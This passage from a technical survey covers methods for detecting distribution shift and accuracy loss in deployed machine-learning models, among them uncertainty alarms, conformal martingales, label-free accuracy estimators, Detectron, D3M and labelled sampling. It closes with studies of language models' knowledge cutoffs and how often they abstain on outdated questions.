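Monitoring the network's uncertainty should produce fewer useless alarms than testing the inputs. If the network gives almost no weight to a feature, a change in that feature barely affects the uncertainty. Baier and colleagues checked this on two artificial datasets that contained both changes in P(y|x) and harmless changes in the inputs. Their uncertainty method detected every change in P(y|x) and raised no false alarms. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature also detected every change but raised 17 false alarms on one dataset and 11 on the other. The feature tests detected changes sooner, after an average of 66 and 50 cases, compared with 133 and 247 for the uncertainty method. The researchers had tuned the sensitivity of both methods on data containing a known drift, which a real operator may not have.

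On ten real datasets, retraining after uncertainty alarms gave better predictions than retraining equally often at even intervals. Retraining equally often after Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms did as well as using uncertainty alarms on one dataset and worse on the other nine. On air-quality data, every retraining schedule tested except the one based on uncertainty alarms made predictions worse than never retraining, including one based on the network's actual errors. A badly timed alarm can therefore make predictions worse as well as waste labels.

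Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in P(y|x) that leaves the inputs unchanged, but they assume such changes are rare. This assumption is least safe in settings such as fraud, where someone gains by making new cases look like old ones.

If a detector monitors uncertainty instead of errors, better calibrated uncertainty might give better alarms. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) tested this on seven of the same datasets in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*. They compared the softmax entropy of an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG and activation shaping. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through during training and averages predictions over weights sampled from it. Activation shaping sets 60% of the features in a late layer to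 zero.

SWAG was clearly the best calibrated on six of the seven datasets, but its alarms were hardly more useful than the ordinary network's. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, averaged 0.426 with SWAG and 0.423 with the ordinary network over the seven datasets. The ensemble took more than twice as long to run as the ordinary network and did no better.

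One explanation is that ADWIN responds to changes in uncertainty, whatever its level. If an overconfident network's average confidence falls from 98% to 93%, ADWIN can still detect the fall, even though the network is badly calibrated throughout. Calibration may matter much less for an alarm based on thousands of probabilities than for somebody acting on a single one. The evidence for this is indirect. Nobody knows when the real datasets drifted, so Winter and colleagues could measure only the quality of the predictions after retraining, not the accuracy of the alarms.

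They also checked whether the timing of the alarms mattered, by retraining the SWAG network equally often at even intervals:

| Data | No retraining | After alarms | Even intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 |
| Electricity prices | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 |
| Webcam in Venice | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Insects, sudden drift | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 |
| Insects, gradual drift | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
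| Insects, gradual and sudden | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 |
| Insects, recurring drift | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 |

Retraining after alarms worked better than retraining at even intervals on three datasets, including the insect dataset with sudden drift, where even intervals were worse than not retraining. On the other four, even intervals did as well or better. On average, this schedule produced almost nine tenths of the improvement that alarms did. This is a much weaker result for uncertainty alarms than Baier and colleagues reported. But the even schedule used the detector's number of retrainings, which ranged from 4 to 52, and an operator without a detector would have had to guess that number.

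The sensitivity settings also ranged from 0.1 for the gas sensors to 10⁻²⁰ for the webcam. Even at 10⁻²⁰, ADWIN raised more than 40 alarms on the webcam images, in which the light and weather kept changing. An operator will probably have to tune this method for a new stream.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Repeated testing produces false alarms, just as testing many features does. An operator who runs one test a day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter level would reduce that number, but the operator would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

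A conformal test martingale can run after every case without this problem. Vovk, Petej and colleagues describe it in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the data are still exchangeable. The gambler's capital at any moment measures the evidence against that claim.

1. Each new case gets a score based on how far the prediction missed, as in conformal prediction.
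2. The case's p-value is the share of all cases so far, including itself, whose scores are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing each p-value, the gambler chooses a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1. The capital is then multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, the gambler bets on low p-values, which mean unusually high scores. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money on average. If the network starts to make larger errors, low p-values become common and the capital grows. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise it from 1 to 111. Since the gambler does not know which way the scores will move, Vovk and colleagues split the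 capital equally between the three bets and redistribute 1% of it at each step.

If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. With a small neural network, the capital typically reached 100 after 55 red wines when the score was the signed error, which also shows whether the prediction is too high or too low. With the absolute error, it took 88. With another kind of model and the absolute error, it typically took 720, and in at least a quarter of the trials no alarm came within 1,000 red wines. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure quick detection, which depends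 heavily on the score.

A score that used only the distance to the nearest training wine, and no labels, detected the change after just 29 red wines. But such a score also reacts to changes in the inputs that do not affect the predictions.

The gambler loses money as long as there is no drift. In simulations with a million exchangeable cases, the typical final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If drift began then, the capital would need roughly 12,000 cases to return to 1, even if every p-value were 0.1. Vovk and colleagues deal with this by comparing the current capital with its value at each earlier moment, as if a new gambler had started with a capital of 1 after every case. The CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when the largest of these ratios reaches a threshold c, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does so when their sum reaches c. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017)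 points out that the classical versions of both procedures make strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change, which the conformal versions avoid.

They offer a weaker guarantee in return, that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases. With a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of one million, the average in simulations was 1.125 million cases, but a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000.

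An operator also has to avoid breaking exchangeability for reasons unrelated to drift. Successive camera frames resemble each other even when nothing has changed, so they are not exchangeable in their original order. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in shuffled batches.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

A standard conformal martingale tests for any change, so it can raise an alarm even when the change is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the martingale to ignore changes in the inputs that it can correct for. It weights the old cases when calculating p-values, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for prediction sets. The martingale then tests a narrower claim, that P(y|x) is unchanged and the inputs have changed only in the way the weights describe.

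WATCH runs this martingale alongside a second one that looks only at the inputs. Once the second martingale detects a change, a small classifier starts to learn the difference between old and new inputs, and its estimates supply the weights. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

| Main martingale | Input martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No change | None |
| No alarm | Change | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
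| Alarm | Change | Covariate shift too large to correct |
| Alarm | No change | Concept drift |

The third row is less certain than it looks. If the inputs and P(y|x) change together, both martingales should rise, and the operator could mistake concept drift for covariate shift.

Prinster and colleagues used data from a survey of medical spending to simulate a change in the population that did not reduce the coverage of the network's prediction intervals. The standard martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed the intervals without raising one. They then brightened some of the images in CIFAR-10. When the change was slight and more than half the images were untouched, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. At the highest level of brightness, with 30% of the images untouched, WATCH also raised an alarm.

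This tolerance did not make WATCH slower to detect concept drift. On three datasets, it needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the drift, almost the same as the standard martingale. A method that directly tracked how often the prediction intervals missed the true value needed 537, 603 and 803 cases with the same 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With the weaker guarantee on the average time to a false alarm, WATCH's advantage over this method was smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

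The first four versions of the paper overstated the range of conditions under which the weighted p-values are independent. The corrected theorem requires each new case to be independent of the order of the earlier cases, given their values. The kind of covariate shift tested in the paper meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments, but anyone who adapts the method to another kind of shift has to check that the condition holds.

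The main martingale needs the true label of each case, so late labels delay its alarms. The input martingale can run immediately, but it cannot show whether a change has made the network less accurate.

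## Telling harmful change from harmless change without labels

A shift is harmful if it lowers the deployed network's performance by more than its operator tolerates. Tests that compare old and new inputs respond to any change, so they raise alarms about harmless shifts too. Other methods use unlabelled data to estimate how much accuracy has fallen, or to test whether it has fallen. These other methods all need an assumption about the new labels that unlabelled data alone cannot confirm.

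### Why every estimate needs an assumption

In the earlier fraud example, suppose that small late-night purchases are 10% of the bank's total. The network classifies all of these as genuine, and it is right about 99% of all other purchases. Its accuracy falls once thieves begin to make such purchases:

| | Late-night purchases that are genuine | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 99% | 99% |
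| This year | 40% | 93.1% |

If the records of amount, hour and merchant look the same in both years, any program that uses only those records must give the same estimate of accuracy for both. If accuracy changed between the years, that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimating a classifier's accuracy after a shift, without new labels, is in general as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data. Even someone who knows the old distribution P(x, y) and the new input distribution P(x) exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if these facts, plus assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible new P(y|x). If two were possible, some classifier would have a different accuracy under each. Anyone who knew the new P(y|x)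 could also use it to build the best possible classifier.

Assuming covariate shift is enough to determine P(y|x), as long as every new input could also have occurred in the old data. Assuming label shift is enough too. However, the two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. Take the earlier scan example, and suppose that the network flags a patient whenever one particular mark is visible. It used to flag 18% of patients and now flags 11.6%:

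| | If this is label shift | If this is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who are ill | 15.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93.1% |

Fewer patients may have a mark associated with a disease either because the disease has become rarer (label shift), which makes the mark weaker evidence of it, or because the mark itself has become rarer (covariate shift), in which case patients with the mark are as likely to have the disease as before. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and show that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier.

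### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence, which assumes that average confidence still matches accuracy on the new data. Garg and colleagues propose a two-step method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that makes a different assumption.

1. On labelled old examples that the network did not train on, find the threshold at which the share of answers with lower confidence equals the error rate.
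2. On the new data, use the share of answers below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose a network gets 10% of the old images wrong, and 10% of its answers on them have a confidence below 62%. If 25% of its answers on new images are below 62%, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. ATC assumes that the share of answers below the threshold still equals the error rate after the shift, but those answers need not be the wrong ones.

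ATC worked well on many image collections. For a network trained on ImageNet, its estimates of accuracy on re-collected photographs were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. Both methods used temperature-scaled networks. The errors were much larger when familiar classes contained new kinds of member, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. On four such collections, ATC was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, and average confidence did worse.

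A toy problem with a reliable cue and a shortcut cue helps explain both results. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly when the shortcut cue's correlation with the label is the only thing that changes. In their model, wrong answers and answers below the threshold occur only where the two cues conflict, so both increase in the same proportion when conflicts become more common. But if the strongest examples of the reliable cue also disappear, the network gets a larger share of the conflicting cases wrong, and ATC overestimates accuracy.

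Feature collapse would cause a similar failure, because ATC counts a confident mistake as evidence of high accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between networks

Miller and colleagues found that networks' accuracies before and after a shift often fall along a straight line, but fitting the line requires new labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated the line without new labels by measuring how often two networks give the same answer. On shifts where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks also followed a line, with almost the same slope and intercept.

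The method therefore needs several networks. It measures how often each pair agrees on old and new inputs, rescales these agreement rates with Φ⁻¹ as Miller and colleagues did, and fits a line. The operator then puts a network's accuracy on old inputs into the line's equation to estimate its accuracy on new ones. On satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, which predicts that a network with 60% accuracy will fall to 54.8%. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 53.1%.

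Baek and colleagues also developed a more elaborate version that uses each network's own agreement with the others. The table shows its average error, in percentage points, next to that of ATC:

| Shift | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected photographs | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Animals, new camera sites | 12.1 | 5.0 |
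| Lymph-node tissue, new hospital | 11.9 | 5.5 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. An operator can see from unlabelled data that agreement is scattered and treat the estimate with suspicion, but ATC has no such check.

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, but copies saved during a single training run can replace them. With these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on a re-collection of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on the re-collected ImageNet photographs. The method does not work for random forests or other older models, whose agreement and accuracy followed different linear trends.

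The check does not detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the bank example, each pair of networks would agree exactly as often this year as last year, so the points would lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, and the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

### Bounding the error with a critic

A method that estimates accuracy well on average can still be badly wrong about one shift. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that existing estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and that the overestimate grows as true accuracy falls. They therefore proposed an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate.

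Their method trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the deployed network on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new inputs minus the rate on old ones. If the critic were always right, this would be exactly the rise in the network's error rate. The true labels are unknown, so the method assumes that they differ from the network's answers no more adversely than the critic's do. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

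new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of old and new examples. For example, suppose that the old error is 10% and that the critic disagrees with the network on 3% of old inputs and 28% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 35%. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ at 1%, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the limit is 38.4%. With 1,000 of each, it is 45.7%.

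The Ben-David bound uses the worst pair of classifiers in a whole set, while this method fixes one of the pair as the deployed network, which makes the bound much tighter. It also leaves out λ, the term that requires new labels, and relies on the assumption about the critic instead. That assumption can fail, as it does in the earlier two-cue example when the shortcut correlation reverses. The most adverse critic is then the classifier that follows the sound cue, which disagrees with the shortcut classifier on 18.5% of old inputs and 81.5% of new ones. Adding this 63-point increase to the original 5% error gives a bound of 68% before the allowance for sampling, but the true error is 95%.

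Such failures were rare in the experiments, which covered 11 image collections. The critic used either all of the network's features or only its logits. The table leaves out networks trained to make old and new features look alike. The last column shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Average distance from the true accuracy | Error not underestimated |
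|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic, all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic, logits only | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic, logits only, no allowance for sampling | 8.3 points | 76% |

An unbiased estimator would be too pessimistic about half the time. ATC is too pessimistic only 30% of the time, which confirms that it leans towards optimism. The critic's limit is safer but often loose, partly because some test sets have as few as 68 images, which makes the allowance for sampling error alone at least 18 points.

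The method is less reliable for networks trained to make features from old and new data look alike. This training makes it hard for the critic to treat old and new data differently, so the discrepancy shrinks whether or not the error does. For these networks, the error limit computed from the logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from their assumption.

### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

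An operator may only need to know whether something is wrong. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test designed for samples as small as ten inputs. It checks how easily a classifier can be trained to fit the training data but disagree with the deployed network on the new inputs. If the training data determine the right answers for those inputs, this should be hard. If it is easy, the deployed network's answers there depend on arbitrary choices made in training.

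Abe and colleagues found that ordinary disagreement within an ensemble adds little to the members' own confidence. Detectron instead trains classifiers to disagree.

1. It trains a new classifier on the original training data, with an extra reward for giving answers that differ from the deployed network's on the new inputs.
2. It trains further classifiers in the same way, each rewarded only for disagreeing on inputs where no earlier one has managed to. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees.
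3. It repeats the process with a batch of held-out old inputs in place of the new ones. If the disagreement rate is significantly higher on the new inputs, it raises an alarm.

The reward for disagreeing has to be small, or the classifiers would become less accurate on the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues give each new input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. With ten inputs, each has a weight of 1/11, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. An earlier theoretical algorithm put training accuracy first by copying the whole training set once for every example in it, which would turn 10,000 examples into 100 million.

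The theorem behind the test shows that if a classifier's disagreement with the deployed network on unseen inputs is higher after deployment by a sufficient margin, the input distribution must have changed. Despite the test's name, the theorem does not show that the network has become less accurate, since the network's answers may be right even where another classifier could plausibly disagree.

Detectron also needs the original training data for as long as the network is in use, and has to train new classifiers for every check. This can be impractical for a hospital that cannot keep the training records or copy them to each device.

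### D3M: train, calibrate, deploy

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which avoids both requirements. D3M draws possible answers from a Bayesian last layer instead of training new classifiers.

The developer uses variational inference to train a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over the logits. The network predicts the class with the highest average probability.

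To calibrate, the developer draws a batch of held-out old inputs, the same size as the batches to be checked later. For each input, the program samples logits, converts them into probabilities and randomly draws a class according to those probabilities. It does this 5,000 times for the whole batch, producing a set of alternative answers each time, and records the highest share of answers in any set that differ from the official ones. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high that maximum normally goes.

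During deployment, D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the stored values. About 10% of batches would trigger an alarm even if nothing had changed.

Suppose that a batch has ten inputs and that each drawn answer independently differs from the official one with probability 10%. The highest number of differences in any one of 5,000 sets is then usually five or six. If the probability rises to 30%, the highest number is usually eight or nine. The alarm therefore depends heavily on how uncertain the network is about the new inputs. If the network is confidently wrong about them, the drawn answers will rarely differ, and D3M may miss the harm.

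Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron and with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a classifier's softmax outputs. They used three datasets on which networks are known to do worse: data from heart patients at new hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a re-collection of CIFAR-10), and the Camelyon17 tissue images. The table shows the share of batches that each method flagged, with D3M's standard deviation between training runs in brackets.

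| Data | Batch size | Tests on outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.38 (0.19) |
| | 20 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 (0.28) |
| | 50 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.69 (0.33) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.40 (0.10) |
| | 20 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.45 (0.10) |
| | 50 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.74 (0.12) |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.89 (0.20) |
| | 20 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.93 (0.05) |
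| | 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 (0.02) |

On CIFAR-10.1, the tests on outputs did about as well as raising alarms at random 10% of the time. Detectron and D3M did far better there and on small batches of tissue images. But on batches of 50 heart patients, a classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones flagged 98% of the batches, more than either Detectron or D3M.

D3M's results varied widely between training runs. On the heart data, the average detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 inputs, and the standard deviation at 20 was larger than the average. With 200 inputs per batch, the rate was at least 99% on all three datasets.

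These figures are probably higher than an operator would achieve, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shift being tested. An operator has no sample of a future shift to tune on. The researchers also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, and kept training until ten runs qualified, but an operator could apply the same filter before deployment.

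The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which excludes concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement implies harm only if disagreement rises by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. No event's probability can rise by more than the distance itself, so this condition can never hold after a real shift, and the proof does not establish that more disagreement means a shift is harmful. Their proof of the converse, that a harmful shift makes more disagreement possible, is sound if the set of classifiers includes the true rule, because that rule fits the old data and disagrees with the network wherever the network is wrong.

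If the network is poorly trained, other classifiers that fit the old data equally well may disagree with it as much on old inputs as on new ones. The detection rate then stays near the false-alarm rate, however large the batch is.

### Hospital records with little lost accuracy

A method that detects most harmful shifts may also flag harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The task was to use about 900 features, such as laboratory results, age and diagnosis, to predict which patients would die within 14 days.

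A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no performance when applied to each half-year from 2018 to 2021, even though the share of patients who died rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020. Almost any alarm would therefore have been false. D3M raised few alarms, and its false-alarm rate stayed low compared with the other methods'.

The second experiment used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly as that share grew, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. A difference this large is easy to detect, so the records from later years are a more useful test of D3M. Those records, however, come from one group of hospitals and cover only one task, and a method can score well on them simply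 by being insensitive to change.

### Labelling a random sample

The direct way to find out whether accuracy has fallen is to label a random sample of recent cases. If the true accuracy is p, the number of labels needed to estimate it to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating an accuracy near 90% takes 138 labels for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, 864 for 2 points and 3,457 for 1 point. The number does not depend on how many cases the network handles, so a bank with a million purchases a day needs no more labels than one with ten thousand. This also holds under concept drift.

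Detecting a large drop takes fewer labels than measuring accuracy precisely. Suppose accuracy used to be 90% and the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop, the operator needs about 70 labels if accuracy has fallen to 80%, 250 if it has fallen to 85%, and 1,470 if it has fallen to 88%.

When the loss is severe, a few labels can work about as well as the methods above. Suppose that a new hospital's images cut a network's accuracy from 95% to 70%. A pathologist who labels ten of them and raises an alarm after two or more errors will detect the loss 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. Without labels, D3M flagged 89% of batches of ten tissue images, with a similar false-alarm rate.

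Many networks do only slightly worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original images, and 50 labels could not reliably show such a small difference. Detectron still flagged 83% of batches of 50, because it responds to a change in the images rather than to the errors themselves. From an alarm, the operator learns that the network's predictions are less certain, but not whether the loss in accuracy is larger than they can tolerate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a closer audit of performance as one possible response to an alarm, and a labelled sample would show whether the loss is tolerable.

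A random sample can still miss harm to a small group. If 3.5% of hospital patients die, 864 random records include only about 30 deaths. If the model correctly predicts 80% of those deaths, the margin of error is 14 percentage points. The operator would have to label extra cases from the rare class or wait for more to accumulate. The sample also has to be random, because a bank that investigates only the purchases its network flags will never find the fraud that the network misses.

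Labels are also unavailable while a prediction can still be stopped. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before predictions reach users, when there are no true answers for comparison, from monitoring afterwards, when those answers can often be collected. Label-free methods are most useful in the first stage and for outcomes that take months to appear.

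### Tracking errors against a tolerance

Checking newly labelled cases every day again raises the problem of repeated testing. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that handles this with a sequential test for harmful shift. The test needs the true label for each prediction, either immediately or after a delay.

A test of this kind can use the gambler from the previous section. The gambler now bets against the claim that the network's error rate is within the tolerated limit, instead of the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose that the old error rate was 10% and that the operator tolerates up to 12%. After each label, the capital is multiplied by

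1 + b(e − 0.12)

where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and b is the size of the bet. With b = 1, an error multiplies the capital by 1.88 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.88. As long as each new case has at most a 12% chance of being an error, Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm at a capital of 100 to 1%.

If the error rate jumps to 25%, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 74 labels. If it rises only to 15%, a bet of this size usually loses money, and the alarm may never sound. A smaller bet, b = 0.25, takes about 170 labels to detect the larger rise and about 1,170 to detect the smaller one. As before, the gambler can split the capital among bets of several sizes.

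This method tolerates a set amount of error, whereas DDM and ADWIN are designed to detect any increase in the error rate. A rise from 10% to 11% would eventually trigger those methods given enough data, but here it is within the limit. The gambler can also bet on a loss other than the error, as long as that loss has a known maximum. For example, a hospital could count a missed illness as 1 and a false alarm as 0.1, and set a limit on the average.

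If true labels never arrive, an operator could use a second model to predict which answers are wrong. The limit on false alarms would then hold only if those predictions did not overstate the errors after the shift. Concept drift could also go unnoticed again.

Late labels delay the alarm, but they do not weaken the guarantee if the operator handles them correctly. A customer may report a fraudulent purchase within days, while the bank can confirm a genuine one only after weeks without a complaint. If the bank fed each label into the test as soon as it arrived, the missed frauds would come first and could trigger a false alarm. The bank can avoid this by waiting a fixed time after each day, such as 60 days, and then entering all of that day's sampled purchases together. With 100 sampled purchases a day, the test would typically detect a jump in the error rate to 25% about 61 days after the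 jump.

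## Outdated knowledge and confidence in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes softmax probabilities over its whole vocabulary. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The right answer to the same question can change after that date, which is concept drift. In a medical example from *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge of the news they date to about October 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American limits and expressed no doubt.

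New users also bring new topics to a deployed model, which is covariate shift. A new search tool or document collection changes the text the model receives along with the question. The provider can also change the model itself without telling its users. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), most providers don't change a version's weights after release, but they may still update the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, left one model out of their study because they could not verify which version the service was running.

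An operator can watch for such updates by regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions whose answers never change. If the results shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the system has changed.

### Accuracy by date

*Mind the Gap* (2021) trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, each from an earlier period than the last, and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. It measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between training and test dates grew.

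Later studies instead tested models by asking them questions about events. In *TiEBe* (2025), which covers notable events around the world, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused to answer more often about the later events. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that accuracy on daily news declines gradually in the months before the training cutoff and faster afterwards. The decline before the cutoff probably occurs because the training text contains little about recent events.

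*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2025 and 2026 on 200 four-option financial questions for each month. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% correctly for January 2025 and 27.2% for February; guessing would give 25%. The paper also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. The model came close to the true figure 87% of the time when the results had appeared before its knowledge began to decline, but only 31% of the time when they appeared after the decline ended. An older model also did somewhat worse on the later quarters, which accounts for about nine points of the drop.

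### Stated and effective cutoffs

Providers usually publish a cutoff date, but it may not match what the model has learned. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

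For three models trained on a collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes of such gaps. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. Old versions of an article can therefore outnumber the current one. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had a Wikipedia cutoff of around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

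Li, Wan and colleagues estimate each model's knowledge cutoff from its answers. They fit its monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, then stays flat at a low level, and they report the first month at the low level as the cutoff. The last column shows the range of the middle 90% of estimates when they resampled the questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at low level | Range |
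|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

These dates are close to the stated ones, but they mark the end of the decline in accuracy. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff, so its knowledge of those months is less complete than the cutoff suggests.

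The effective cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 American facts tied to specific dates, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They scored accuracy only on interest-rate decisions and on facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Yet Pęzik and colleagues, who asked about news events, put the same model's cutoff at October 2023. A model can probably learn from a few articles that an event happened and still fail to retain exact monthly figures.

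Some models have more than one knowledge cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Its stated cutoff, January 2025, matches only the second drop. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that when small open models were asked 18 questions whose answers change regularly, their answers did not consistently point to one current year.

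### Whether a model signals that its knowledge has ended

Outdated knowledge does less harm if the model declines to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after the last drop in accuracy and Grok 4 declined 77%, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, declined only 32%. The larger of two Gemma 3 models declined 46%, and the smaller declined 13%.

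Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff does not help much. Grok 4 gave November 2023, about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy fell.

Qian and colleagues had each model choose a value and state whether it knew the value or was guessing. Their main finding is that models often deny knowledge they have. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the scored facts but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. Facts from after a model's effective cutoff are more relevant to drift. GPT-5 denied knowing practically all of these, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o denied knowing 96% and 97%. Llama 3.3 70B still claimed to know 22% of them, and its claims continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. That gap stayed at six or seven quarters when the researchers changed their threshold. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70%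 of all the facts, though their accuracy was little better than chance.

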